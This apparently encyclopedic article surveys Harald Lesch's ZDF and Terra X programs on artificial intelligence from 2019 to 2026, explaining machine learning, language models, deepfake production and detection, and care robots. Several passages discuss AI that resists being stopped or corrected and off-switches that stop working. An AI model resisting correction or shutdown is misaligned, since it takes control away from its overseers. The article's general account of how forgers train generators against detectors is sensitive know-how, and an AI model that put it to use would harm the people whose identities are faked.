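# Harald Lesch's ZDF and Terra X programs on artificial intelligence

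## The programs and their early treatment of AI, 2016 to 2022

Harald Lesch, born in 1960, is a German astrophysicist, natural philosopher and television presenter. Since 2008 he has presented science programs for ZDF, one of Germany's two national public television broadcasters. Several deal with artificial intelligence (AI). They cover what it can do, what it lacks, which jobs it may take over, who decides how people use it, and how it helps forgers. The programs run on television and YouTube, some under the title Leschs Kosmos ("Lesch's Cosmos") and others under Terra X, ZDF's brand for documentaries on science, nature and history.

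### Lesch and his three formats

Lesch has been professor of theoretical astrophysics at LMU Munich since 1995 and professor of philosophy of science at the Munich University of Philosophy since 2002, according to the latter. His doctoral thesis dealt with plasma in the cores of active galaxies, so he speaks about AI as a physicist and philosopher who interprets other people's research. Among other prizes for explaining science, he
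received the German Research Foundation's Communicator Award in 2005, and Leschs Kosmos won a German Television Award in 2020.

In a brochure that ZDF published in 2018, Lesch said that he spoke about his work in German and without technical terms. In an interview in the same brochure, he distinguished science that is "only" interesting, such as dark matter, from topics that directly affect people's bodies and minds, such as fine dust or sugar. He said society would have to set limits on some of these, and he wanted to show viewers where choices had to be made. His AI programs mostly follow this approach, spending more time on the consequences of the machines than on how they work.

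Leschs Kosmos is the oldest of the three relevant formats. ZDF created it in 2014 by renaming Abenteuer Forschung, a magazine Lesch had presented since September 2008. Critic, Sir!'s *Leschs Kosmos*, an online television guide entry, dates the first episode under the new name to 4 February 2014. The program ran monthly, late on Tuesday evenings, with one subject per episode. Two special editions in 2021, on extreme weather and on vaccination, lasted 32 and 35 minutes, according to TheTVDB's *Leschs Kosmos* (2010), a television series database entry.

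The YouTube channel Terra X Lesch & Co followed on 3 February 2016. Lesch is its best-known presenter; TheTVDB's *Terra X Lesch & Co* (2018) also names Philip Häusser and Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim. ZDF recorded Lesch's videos in a basement room of its Bavarian studio, once a store for props and experiments, and released a new video every Wednesday afternoon. In 2018 the broadcaster gave their length as five to ten minutes and counted more than 330,000 subscribers. About two thirds of the users were aged 18 to 34, the audience ZDF wanted the channel to reach and one that a late-evening television slot is unlikely to attract. ZDF has since released fewer videos. TheTVDB lists 55 for 2019, 21 for 2022 and 16 for 2024, with an average length of 12 minutes.

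Terra X Harald Lesch, the newest format, takes Lesch out of the studio to visit researchers. Its first film ran on 21 May 2024, and the films average 28 minutes. The series description in TheTVDB's *Terra X Harald Lesch* (2024) lists AI among its themes, along with climate change, the energy crisis and medicine. The series was still running in 2026. In *Terra X*, a page about one of the films, the production company ndf announced a ZDF broadcast for 10 March of that year at 22:50.

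### Machine learning, and two meanings of control

Most of what these programs call AI is machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, but for many tasks nobody can write them. A doctor can recognize a tumor on a scan, for example, without being able to define one by the brightness of individual pixels. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, such as thousands of scans labeled with the correct diagnosis, and a model with a very large number of adjustable values. The model produces a diagnosis, compares it with the correct one and adjusts its values slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, it can often classify new scans. A neural network is a common type of model built from layers of simple calculating units, and "deep learning" is machine learning with many such layers.

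Two consequences of training a system on examples recur in Lesch's programs. The trained system contains only what was in its examples, including their gaps and prejudices. Its "knowledge" consists of numbers, and even its makers can seldom tell from them why it gave a particular answer.

Zahn (2024), in the children's book *Was ist Künstliche Intelligenz*, finds AI in everyday life wherever a computer program keeps learning, for example in a streaming service that suggests the next series. The technique is older than the current excitement about it. Mattern and Wagner (2026) note, from dictionary statistics, that German newspapers hardly used the phrase "new AI" before 2022. Lesch's early programs date from before language models such as ChatGPT, the subject of a livestream in 2023, reached the general public. Their examples are software that reads medical images, steers cars or swaps faces.

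People use the word "control" for two different worries about AI. One concerns social control, the ability of people and institutions to decide how AI is used. It weakens when an employer lets software sort job applicants and no law or works council can object, even if the software does exactly what its makers intended. The other is loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Social control depends on rules, supervision and public debate. Preventing loss of control also requires technical research, because makers need to know how to shape a system's behavior.

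Announcements of the programs seldom make the distinction. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) advertised a later edition of Leschs Kosmos, featuring a TUM researcher as a guest, in *New interview about the impact of AI on our lives*. According to the announcement, Lesch explains why people must respond to AI now "to maintain control". The rest of the announcement is about AI texts, AI images and daily life, so "control" more likely means social control.

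### "Knocked out by AI?": the 2019 episode

Lesch had already raised the question of control on television in "K.O. durch KI? Keine Angst vor schlauen Maschinen" (roughly, "Knocked out by AI? Don't be afraid of clever machines"), an episode of Leschs Kosmos. The episode was online by 6 November 2019, the date on tutory's *Zeit für K.I* (2019), an ethics worksheet that links to the full episode on YouTube. The worksheet includes the YouTube description, which raises the question of what happens when AI becomes a rival, when it drives better than people or recognizes diseases more cleverly than doctors, and when robots do the jobs.

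*Dokumentarfilme und Unterrichtsanregungen zum Thema Künstliche Intelligenz* (Streier and Lukannek, 2023), a handout for religion teachers in the Catholic diocese of Essen, gives the fullest account of the content. It lists topics including self-driving cars, ethical dilemmas, deep learning on medical images, recruitment tests and robots for emergencies. It also reflects the argument that computers should help people decide faster and better but leave the decision itself to people, because AI only recognizes patterns, can be only as good as its data and cannot exercise judgment.

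Lesch made a related point outside ZDF, in a lecture at the Munich adult education center. Ingo Schenk announced the lecture in //next, an online magazine of the insurer ERGO, and wrote that it was about what happens to human perception when people rely on algorithms that recognize correlations but not causes.

Streier and Lukannek also summarized, in note form and in their own words, what Lesch said in the episode about people and intelligent machines. According to their summary, he said that machines will win every board game but will not be pleased about it. They cannot explain how they reached their decisions, and people cannot punish them. He said that people experience things, whereas machines function, and that happiness, meaning and contentment will remain hidden from machines forever. He then demanded that people set limits for the machines and settle the question of power once and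 for all, because people switch the machines on and off and have dignity, a self and a will. In this summary, people do not need to understand the machines, because the machines "have to obey".

As a statement about social control, this is clear enough: people should decide, and they should not hide behind a machine when they do. But the same handout lists whether AI will take over control as one of the episode's topics, and on that question the argument is weaker. "They have to obey" expresses what ought to happen, and whether engineers can build a machine that reliably obeys is a separate, technical question. The appeal to the off switch assumes that people could still use it, which they could not if they had lost control. Lesch's own remark that machines cannot explain their decisions weakens his argument, because people will find it harder to notice that a system has departed from its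 purpose if they cannot follow how it decides. His confidence was easier to defend in 2019, when the systems on show were narrow ones for reading scans or steering cars, since a diagnosis program cannot resist being shut down.

Teachers seem to have used the episode mainly to discuss rules. The tutory worksheet had pupils list the dangers and opportunities mentioned in the episode, rank them, and then devise laws to contain the dangers. A separate exercise for faster pupils quoted a much darker forecast by the American writer Marshall Brain, that humans will become as insignificant as cockroaches.

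### The deepfake video

By 2021 the YouTube channel had turned to the problem of people deliberately misusing AI, with a video titled "Deepfakes – der Manipulation ausgeliefert?" ("Deepfakes: at the mercy of manipulation?"). A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The video's makers faked Lesch's face for it. In *Deepfake*, Schenk recommended the video to the readers of //next and quoted Lesch's explanation from the channel that the technique can produce a video of somebody saying or doing "things that they have never said or done".

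Schenk says that a program learns what a person looks like and which facial expressions the person has, and that a click of the mouse then transfers the face to anybody else. Madeira and Albrecht (2025) explain the technique in *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes*, a study for the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment. Face swaps often rely on an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder turns a picture of a face into a compact mathematical description of its expression, such as how the mouth and eyes shift between rest and a smile. The decoder uses such a description to put a face into a picture.

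Suppose a forger wants to put a politician's face on an actor. The forger usually collects many pictures of both and trains one shared encoder with two decoders, one to rebuild each face. Because the encoder is shared, it learns to represent a smile or a turned head the same way for both people. The forger then runs each frame of a video of the actor through the encoder and the politician's decoder. This produces the politician's face with the actor's expression, which software blends into the original frame.

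Face swapping produces only moving pictures. To make a person appear to *say* something, the forger also needs a voice and matching lip movements. Madeira and Albrecht treat these as further techniques. Some programs imitate a particular voice, while "reenactment" transfers an actor's facial movements to the target person. Lesch's sentence therefore describes more than face swapping alone can do, though forgers can easily combine the methods.

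The quality depends above all on the training material. The more expressions and camera angles it contains, the more realistic the swap. Many well-known deepfakes therefore show people with a large media presence, such as Joe Biden or Olaf Scholz, and a presenter with years of weekly videos online is a convenient target for the same reason. Viewers can recognize poor fakes by blurred patches, odd-sounding speech or mismatched movements, but these flaws are becoming less helpful. A few minutes of recordings can now be enough to imitate a voice, and researchers are trying to reduce the material needed for images and video as well, which greatly increases the number of possible victims. Schenk already mentioned free deepfake programs for everyone. Madeira and Albrecht add that developers often design such tools for users with little technical knowledge, and that hardware requirements keep falling.

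### The race between forgery and detection

Introducing the video, Schenk described a race in which fakes rapidly become more lifelike while others use AI to expose them. Madeira and Albrecht call it a cat-and-mouse game and judge that the detectors keep lagging behind.

No detector can currently judge an arbitrary clip from the internet reliably. Some detectors look for the tiny changes in skin color that come with a real person's pulse, others for inconsistencies in the file or unusual relations between neighboring pixels. Several reach success rates of 90 percent or more, but developers measure these rates on a particular set of material and for particular methods of forgery. Performance usually drops sharply with other images, another form of compression or a fake from a different kind of AI. Madeira and Albrecht describe a general detector as an unsolved problem, but they still consider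 the specialized ones useful because they make it harder to spread fakes.

The lag has a technical cause. Many deepfakes come from a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces a fake, and the discriminator estimates whether the picture is real. The generator uses that estimate to improve with every round. A forger who gets hold of a good detector can use it as the discriminator and train the generator to produce fakes that the detector misses. Researchers therefore face a dilemma, because publishing a detector makes their work more transparent but also lets forgers train against it.

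Madeira and Albrecht published in December 2025, but their chapter on detection relies largely on studies from 2021 to 2024. It is therefore more reliable on how forgery and detection compete than on which was ahead at the end of 2025. They also report that software can now alter image and sound during a live stream or video conference, so a live conversation no longer proves who is at the other end.

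It is less certain how much damage deepfakes cause. Madeira and Albrecht found no reliable figures on how widely people use them. They warn that the mere suspicion of a fake can undermine trust in genuine news, but they also cite doubts about whether deepfakes used as disinformation have the special persuasive power that German courts ascribe to film and sound. Because detection lags, some developers instead mark genuine recordings with digital watermarks or cryptographic signatures that let a viewer trace them to their origin. Forgers can tamper with or bypass these marks too. Lesch returned to deepfakes in a 2026 film about AI clips.

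## 2023: ChatGPT, control and robots at work

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months anyone with an internet connection could use it to write text. Lesch's programs had so far dealt with software that reads scans or steers cars. They now turned to language models, and then to which work people would still do themselves.

### The discussion with Hannah Bast

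"ChatGPT & Co – wie intelligent ist KI?" ("ChatGPT and co.: how intelligent is AI?") appeared on Terra X Lesch & Co on 21 June 2023. At 98 minutes, it was about eight times as long as the channel's average video. Lesch's guest was Hannah Bast, professor of algorithms and data structures at the University of Freiburg, and the science editor Marco Smolla joined them. The description in TheTVDB's *ChatGPT & Co* (2023) contains two questions: whether ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Bard and OpenAI's image generator Dall-E are the breakthrough for artificial intelligence, and what dangers further development could bring.

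Schenk recommended the discussion in //next and listed its topics. Bast explained how language models and neural networks work and how they differ from search engines and from programs written by people. The group also discussed why the chatbots were succeeding just then, how quickly they would develop, and how they would affect jobs, the economy and society. Bast tried out AI systems live. Schenk praised these demonstrations as vivid but did not say which tasks Bast set or how well the systems did.

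### How a language model produces an answer

A language model estimates which word comes next in a text. Dein SPIEGEL (2024), a German children's magazine, describes the training as months of filling in gaps. In its example, the program learns to complete "Florian Wirtz schießt den Ball aufs ..." (the footballer Florian Wirtz "shoots the ball at the ...") with "Tor" (goal).

Early in training, the model might give "Tor" a probability of only 2 percent. The training software checks which word follows in the text and calculates an error, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. At 2 percent the error is about 3.9, and at 90 percent it is about 0.1. As in other machine learning, the software then adjusts the model's values to reduce the error, repeating this for billions of words. The model learns without being explicitly taught that "aufs" requires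 a neuter noun and that footballers aim at goals, because both improve its predictions.

The trained model writes by the same operation, one word at a time. Here it continues the magazine's sentence. All the probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Next word, with invented probabilities |
|---|---|
| ... schießt den Ball aufs | Tor (goal) 90%, Netz (net) 4%, all others 6% |
| ... schießt den Ball aufs Tor | full stop 60%, und (and) 25%, all others 15% |
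| ... schießt den Ball aufs Tor und | trifft (scores) 55%, verfehlt (misses) 10%, all others 35% |

After each step, the software adds the chosen word to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "Tor und trifft" has a probability of 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.55, or about 12 percent. The software can always choose the most likely word, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random drawing, the same question can produce different answers. Real models work with fragments of words, and they use all or most of the preceding conversation to calculate the next word, according to an expert interviewed by bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education.

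The last row of the table also shows how a fluent sentence can be false. "Trifft" and "verfehlt" are equally good German, and which one is true depends on what happened in the match. The model had no access to the match, so if it writes that Wirtz scored, it does so because that continuation is more common in such texts. The more common continuation is usually correct for well-documented facts but often wrong for obscure ones.

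A model with only this training continues texts but does not reliably answer questions. In March 2023, a speaker at a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing for German journalists said that the training texts contain little dialogue. Developers therefore use special methods to bring out the model's ability to converse. In the best-known method, people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, and developers train it further on those judgments.

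### Search engines and hand-written programs

A search engine, by contrast, collects web pages before anybody asks a question and builds an index that lists the pages on which each word occurs. Somebody who types "Wirtz Tor" gets pages that contain both words, ranked by how useful they are likely to be, and can open a match report and see who wrote it. ChatGPT's makers also store texts for the training, but the finished model consists of adjusted values. It can reproduce some passages that occurred often in the training texts, but it has no index that leads from an answer back to a page. The account in Dein SPIEGEL, in which the makers first "stored" billions of words, might wrongly suggest that ChatGPT looks things up as a search engine does.

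ChatGPT's knowledge has a cutoff date because it comes from texts published before its makers collected them. *Was ist und wie funktioniert ChatGPT?*, a set of lecture slides by Beckstein from Jena, describes ChatGPT as a single system that does not go on learning and has the same fixed state of knowledge for all users. At the time of Bast's discussion with Lesch, the free version had data only up to 2021, so it had no information about a match played the previous Saturday, which a search engine would find at once. Developers have since built chatbots that can search the web and write answers from the pages they find.

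A hand-written program would need rules for grammar, football and everything else that people write about. Beckstein expects that such a program would be immensely complex and probably impossible to understand, and calls the alternative "programming by adjusting". Errors are harder to fix with this method because developers can't look for a faulty line and correct it, as they could in a hand-written program. Instead, they train the language model on more examples, then test whether the error is gone and whether they have introduced new ones.

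### Breakthrough or parrot?

Whether this was a breakthrough depends partly on whether the method itself had to be new. The speaker at the March briefing said that the basic method was 50 years old, but that the amount of text and the size of the models had changed, and that OpenAI had made progress in using the learned abilities flexibly. A year after the discussion, Dein SPIEGEL quoted Bast as calling the technology a revolution comparable to the invention of the internet. The magazine contrasted her view with that of researchers who compare language models to parrots.

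According to the parrot comparison, a system trained only on which words follow which others can repeat sentences without understanding any of them. The counterargument is that good prediction can take more than repetition. To complete "4,817 times 362 is", a system has to calculate unless that exact problem was in its training data. To complete the sentence in which a detective names the murderer, it has to draw conclusions from the clues. The speaker at the March briefing called the task "AI complete", meaning that a system that masters it can do almost anything in AI. Both sides agree that the models work by predicting words, but they disagree about what a model has to learn to predict well.

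A conversation with a chatbot is poor evidence for either side. In the Turing test, a person exchanges messages with an unseen partner and judges whether it is a machine. The expert in the bpb interview mentioned the view that this test really exposes people's tendency to mistake eloquence for intelligence. Tasks with checkable answers are better evidence, and by late 2026 the results on them had made the parrot comparison outdated. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's language model Gemini solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that sets new problems every year. The contest's coordinators graded the solutions and certified them at gold-medal level. Language models have since also solved research problems that had been open for decades. Success at mathematics does not answer Lesch's later objection that AI has no inner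 perspective, because that objection is about experience.

### Dangers, in June 2023 and since

The discussion's second question came three weeks after the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, Heil interviewed the writer Karl von Wendt about such warnings. The interview names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, among those issuing them.

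Schenk's list of topics, however, points to more ordinary dangers. It includes jobs, the economy and society, but not machines that nobody can stop. German researchers discussed similar topics that spring. According to Science Media Center's *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, the March briefing covered unemployment and the retraining that many people would need. A speaker also foresaw a temptation to let machines make decisions in law and medicine. That last danger concerns social control, because courts and clinics would choose to hand over decisions when doing so is quick and cheap.

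Budrich and Esser (2023) observed in *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft?*, an article on the risks of AI, that people in the public debate of 2023 attributed human traits to computers, mostly bad ones such as a hunger for power. This picture is misleading even if one takes loss of control seriously. A system can do great damage without wanting power in any human sense if its makers have given it a goal that differs slightly from what they meant and cannot correct it afterwards.

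German television has since moved closer to that subject. In October 2026 guests on the ZDF talk show "Markus Lanz" argued about whether AI was already superintelligent, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* A month later, leading computer scientists discussed the possible extinction of civilization in a documentary on ARD, the other national public broadcaster. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger called it perhaps the most important documentary of the year.

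### "Achtung, KI!" and the call to respond now

Leschs Kosmos covered the same technology in "Achtung, KI! Wie wird sich unser Leben ändern?" ("Watch out, AI! How will our lives change?"). A 2023 broadcast is plausible but not established, because TUM's announcement is undated and the references to AI-generated texts and images fit any time after the release of ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether the episode ran before or after the one on demographic change.

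The guest from TUM was Nicolas Berberich, a doctoral candidate who works with Gordon Cheng at the Chair of Cognitive Systems. The TUM profile page *Nicolas Berberich* lists degrees in electrical engineering, robotics, the philosophy of science and technology, and neuroengineering, which connects technical devices with the nervous system. He also spent time at a Japanese AI research project in Kyoto and at Georgetown University in Washington, where one of the host institutes specializes in ethics. The announcement gives only the general theme of his contribution, AI and what it means for the future. With his background, he could have spoken about how engineers control machines or how society should use them.

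Lesch's argument is known only from the announcement's sentence about responding now to keep control, and either meaning of control could explain the urgency. If he meant social control, the reason would be that rules become harder to impose once schools and offices have organized their work around a product that a few companies own. The moderator of another Science Media Center briefing, in December 2023, said that the market power of a few AI companies and their lack of accountability had in part become worse. Lesch may instead have meant loss of control, in which case researchers would have to learn how to stop and correct AI systems before the systems become too capable to be stopped.

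In its announcement, TUM writes that the program covers machines that "continuously learn and improve", which seems to support the idea that people could lose control of AI. A machine that kept changing after its makers had tested it could drift away from what they intended. But ChatGPT, as Beckstein described it, did not keep learning from its users between releases. It improved when the company trained and released a new version, and people could have delayed or refused each release. This was more reassuring in 2023 than it is in late 2026, when AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of the research behind the next version.

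Lesch probably meant social control, but the sources do not confirm this, and a viewer who had read about the extinction warnings could easily have understood him the other way.

### Robots for an aging country

On 24 October 2023, Lesch and Liyang Zhao presented the question "How do we manage demographic change?" on Leschs Kosmos, according to TUM (2023). In Germany, the large generations born in the 1950s and 1960s are retiring and smaller ones are replacing them, so the country has fewer workers just as more old people need care. Three researchers from Munich showed technology that might help.

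Abdeldjallil Naceri presented GARMI, a two-armed nursing robot on wheels that TUM is developing for the care of older people. Its job is much harder than that of a conventional factory robot, which repeats a fixed movement behind a safety fence. In a home, furniture gets moved, cups differ, and the person next to the robot may be frail, so a mistake can break a bone. The robot has to recognize objects and places, and its arms have to sense a touch and give way. Training it is also harder than training a chatbot. The internet supplies billions of sentences for practice, but there is no comparable collection of recordings that shows how much pressure a hand needs to steady somebody getting out of bed.

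Dirk Wilhelm of the Klinikum rechts der Isar, TUM's university hospital, performed a remote ultrasound examination. In such systems, the doctor usually moves a control device, and a robot arm beside the patient copies the movement with the ultrasound probe. The doctor receives the images, often with a signal of how hard the probe is pressing. The technique can help rural areas that lack a specialist, but a doctor still performs the whole examination, so it saves travel and hardly any medical working time. It does not necessarily involve AI, since remote control works without a learning system.

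Achim Lilienthal presented KI.FABRIK Bayern ("AI factory Bavaria"), which TUM's summary calls the factory of the future. Factories have long used robots, but engineers have to program them for each task, which is worthwhile mainly when a factory makes the same part many thousands of times. Robots that learn and adapt could also handle small batches and changing products. A manufacturer could then maintain production with fewer people, so KI.FABRIK is the most direct answer of the three to a labor shortage.

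In "K.O. durch KI?", four years earlier, Leschs Kosmos had introduced AI as a rival that might take people's jobs. Here the problem is a shortage of workers. Germany can have both unemployment caused by AI and a shortage of nurses, because they affect different parts of the economy. Language models write, translate and program, so they first threaten the jobs of people who work at a screen, while care homes need people who can lift, wash and comfort. A translator who loses work to a chatbot can't fill a vacancy in a care home without the retraining mentioned in the March briefing, and perhaps not even with it.

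The difference in tone from "Achtung, KI!" comes largely from the questions. "How will our lives change?" treats AI as a force people have to respond to, which easily leads to a warning, while "How do we manage demographic change?" starts with a shortage that robots could help with. The choice of guests probably also contributed, since people who work on such machines naturally show what they may be good for. However, TUM named only guests connected with its own research, and others may have been more skeptical.

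Even so, the hopeful episode leads back to the question of who decides. If GARMI fetches the water and clears the table, a nurse has more time to sit with a patient, but the operator of the home can also use the saved hours to justify employing fewer nurses. The outcome depends on staffing rules, budgets and whether nurses and residents have a say.

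## 2024 to 2026: what AI lacks, and the danger of fakes

In May 2025 ZDF released three new films in the series "Terra X: Die großen Fragen" ("The big questions"), in which Lesch explores the soul, fate and life on other planets. Marion Leibrecht of ZDF interviewed him for the launch and asked whether AI could help people answer existential questions in future. Lesch said no, and his reasons are in the interview transcript.

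### No inner perspective

In the transcript of ZDF's *Harald Lesch*, Lesch argues that AI is an algorithm that decides and judges purely by statistics, even when people leave it to itself. He says it lacks an "inner perspective" (Innenperspektive), that of something that extends through time and space, has had experiences, and has hopes, visions and dreams. He concludes that AI cannot help with existential questions because they depend on this perspective.

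The claim about statistics describes fairly well how developers make a language model, since they train it to estimate which word comes next. But the claim has become hard to defend as a limit on what the finished model can do, and the best evidence against it comes from mathematics.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann put forward a hypothesis about the points where a formula called the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann suspected that all of them, apart from a well-understood group, lie on one straight line. Computers later checked more than ten trillion of them and found no exception. Mathematicians had good reason not to consider the matter settled by this statistical evidence. A well-known formula for counting primes gives too high a number in every case checked, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes give too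 low a number.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's language model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean accepts a step only if it follows logically from earlier ones, regardless of how often similar steps occur in textbooks.

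"Statistics" therefore describes the machinery but gives little indication of what it can work out, just as "electrical signals" describes the brain. Developers now also train models by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever led to correct ones. Lesch could reply that a person steered the work. Alpöge did guide the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was a joint achievement, but Claude's part in it was not repetition, because there was no earlier proof to repeat.

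However, the proof is not evidence about an inner perspective. Anyone can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, and its validity does not depend on what its author felt. In the 2019 episode, according to the handout for religion teachers, Lesch said that machines would win every board game but would not be pleased about it. The same may be true of the most famous problem in mathematics. Only people who believe that reasoning requires experience must now either accept that Claude has experiences or give up that belief. Lesch does not need that belief, so he can drop his claim about statistics and keep the one about the inner perspective.

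That claim is harder to test. Lesch's definition combines having a history and a place in the world with feeling something about them. A robot that moves around a care home and remembers yesterday has a little of that history and place, but nobody has a reliable test for feeling. A chatbot's statements about its feelings don't show whether it has any, because it learned from texts by people who had feelings and could write the same sentences without them. Some philosophers think that experience depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, and they accept that an AI could have an inner perspective. Others think experience depends on having a living body.

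Lesch seems closer to the second group. In the same interview, he argued that aliens must resemble people because evolution fits eyes to the light of a star and ears to an atmosphere. But he also called the brain "our CPU", and he took seriously the question of whether plants have souls, having been amazed by research on a plant that changes the shape of its leaves depending on its neighbors. Given that openness, his flat denial for machines sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

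### Can AI help with questions it has not lived?

His conclusion is too broad for his own series. Whether people are alone in the universe is a factual question, and software without hopes or dreams could help answer it by finding an unusual signal in a telescope's recordings.

How to face death is a different kind of question, but even there someone can help without having been through the same thing. A doctor who has never been seriously ill can help a patient decide about a treatment. Lesch could object that the doctor at least knows fear, whereas a chatbot only passes on what people who knew it have written. But a chatbot can still help by setting out what Epicurus and Kierkegaard thought about death, or by pointing out that two of the reader's reasons contradict each other.

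AI cannot take on the consequences of a decision about how to live, because the person who asks has to live with the answer. Lesch's argument holds up well in this narrower form, as a claim about who must decide. It also fits his remark in the interview that nobody can answer the big questions conclusively. If so, much of the value lies in thinking them through, and a helper without an inner perspective can contribute to that.

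Lesch ended his answer with a joke in which somebody asks an AI whether God exists and it replies, "There is now." The joke closely resembles the ending of "Answer", a 1954 short story by the American writer Fredric Brown. In the story, a man hears the reply and rushes to switch the machine off, but lightning kills him and fuses the switch. Lesch's version makes fun of people who expect revelations from a computer, while Brown's ending is about losing control of the machine, because the kind of off switch Lesch had relied on in 2019 no longer works.

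### A film about clips that nobody filmed

The series Terra X Harald Lesch took up AI in the summer of 2026. The four episodes that TheTVDB lists for January to April of that year are about happiness, the climate, fear and power cuts, and none has AI in its title. In the film on fear, "Das Zeitalter der Angst" ("The Age of Fear"), Lesch asked how people can counter fear before populists exploit it. ndf named pandemic, inflation, war, climate change, migration and "technological upheavals" as causes of fear, but did not mention AI.

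ZDF announced the film on AI clips and deepfakes on 28 July 2026 in the press release *Terra X Harald Lesch im ZDF über KI-Clips und Deepfakes* (2026). The broadcaster warned that deceptively real AI videos were flooding the digital world and blurring the line between real and unreal, and asked how the technology had reached this point.

Much of the answer is a new way of making videos. For the face swaps in Lesch's earlier deepfake video, a forger needs footage of one person and pictures of another. A text-to-video generator needs only a written description, such as "a policeman leads a dog through falling snow", and soon produces a clip of a policeman, a dog and a street that never existed. Most of these generators use diffusion, a method in which a model learns to remove noise from pictures.

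To train the model, developers collect a huge number of clips with descriptions. The software mixes each clip with random noise, like the flicker on an old television without a signal, and the model has to estimate the noise. For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.8 and a random noise value of −0.5. If the software gives the picture a weight of 0.6 and the noise a weight of 0.8, the mixture is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.08. If the model estimates the noise at −0.4, its error, the squared difference, is 0.01. Subtracting this estimate gives a brightness of (0.08 + 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.67 instead of 0.8. The software then adjusts the model to reduce the error. It repeats this with other clips and other amounts of noise, up to the point where almost nothing of the picture is left. Because the model also receives the descriptions, it learns which patterns go with "snow" or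 "dog".

To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise. The model uses the typed sentence to estimate the noise, the software removes part of it, and the two steps repeat. After perhaps a few dozen rounds, a clean clip remains. Many generators calculate each estimate twice, with and without the sentence, and exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the sentence more closely. The model usually works on many frames at once, which helps keep a dog from changing color halfway through the clip.

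The result resembles what clips with that description usually show. As in a language model's sentences, details can be typical but wrong. For example, a uniform may look like many others without matching any of them.

### Muñoz's four horsemen

Lesch asked Katja Muñoz about the dangers of AI. She is a senior research fellow at DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, and studies influencers, disinformation and the effects of AI on elections. *Harald Lesch fragt nach KI-Gefahren* (Oferath, 2026) reports that Muñoz told him of "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", by which she meant four errors of thinking that make people especially easy to manipulate.

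Oferath's summary gives the number of errors but doesn't name them. Research on disinformation describes several that would fit, though Muñoz may have chosen others. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out information that supports one's views and dismiss the rest. *When our thoughts lead us astray*, a guide by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), gives the example of people who already dislike a group and therefore readily believe false reports about it. The guide also covers availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ten vivid clips of street violence can therefore make a quiet city seem dangerous. Repetition also makes people more inclined to believe a statement, even if they first saw it in a fake.

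Wannenmacher (2026), in *Wer eine Person mag, erkennt deren politischen Deepfake schlechter*, reported on a study in which people who liked the person shown were worse at recognizing political deepfakes. This may be surprising, since admirers know a politician's face and voice better. The study found a correlation, which does not show whether affection itself makes deepfakes harder to recognize.

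Errors of thinking become more important as the technical flaws in fakes disappear. A viewer who can no longer spot a fake by its blurred fingers can still ask who published a clip and why it is so welcome. But this approach places the burden on the individual. Muñoz's own *Disinformation and the Role of Social Media Influencers* (2025) argues that the main threat to democracy is the manipulation of distribution, which decides whose voices reach a large audience, and that the accuracy of content comes second. A genuine but misleading clip pushed by thousands of accounts can do far more political damage than a brilliant fake that twelve people see.

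Euronews' *Netzwerk auf Youtube* (2026) described a network of YouTube videos in which AI-generated experts analyze German politics. The experts are invented, not copies of real people. LZ (2026) reported that the foreign disinformation campaign "Matryoshka" had circulated fake videos with the logo of MDR, a regional public broadcaster, taking advantage of viewers' trust in it. Political parties also use the technology openly. *A new face of political advertising*, a study of the 2025 federal election campaign on social media, found that the far-right AfD used many more AI images than other parties, mainly for emotional and ideological messages. Most of the images looked like photographs, and many had no clear label.

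A deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. In the same summer, ZDF announced a report in *Deepfakes* about two women, Atessa and Theresia, who suffered panic attacks and self-doubt after learning how others had used their identities. Better thinking by viewers would hardly protect them. They need laws against making and sharing such material, and platforms that remove it.

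### ZDF's own AI pictures

Lesch's film came from a broadcaster that had recently failed at the same task. In February 2026 ZDF's main evening news magazine, "heute journal", showed a report on operations by the US immigration authority ICE. Statement's polemical article *AI Scandal at ZDF Exposes German Public Media’s US Bias* dates the broadcast to 15 February. According to *ZDF*, an article by the technology news site heise, one scene appeared to show officers taking children from their mother. It was made with OpenAI's video generator Sora, whose watermark was clearly visible. The officer's crest was invented and the uniform generic. Just before the report, the presenter had told viewers that not all such videos were real.

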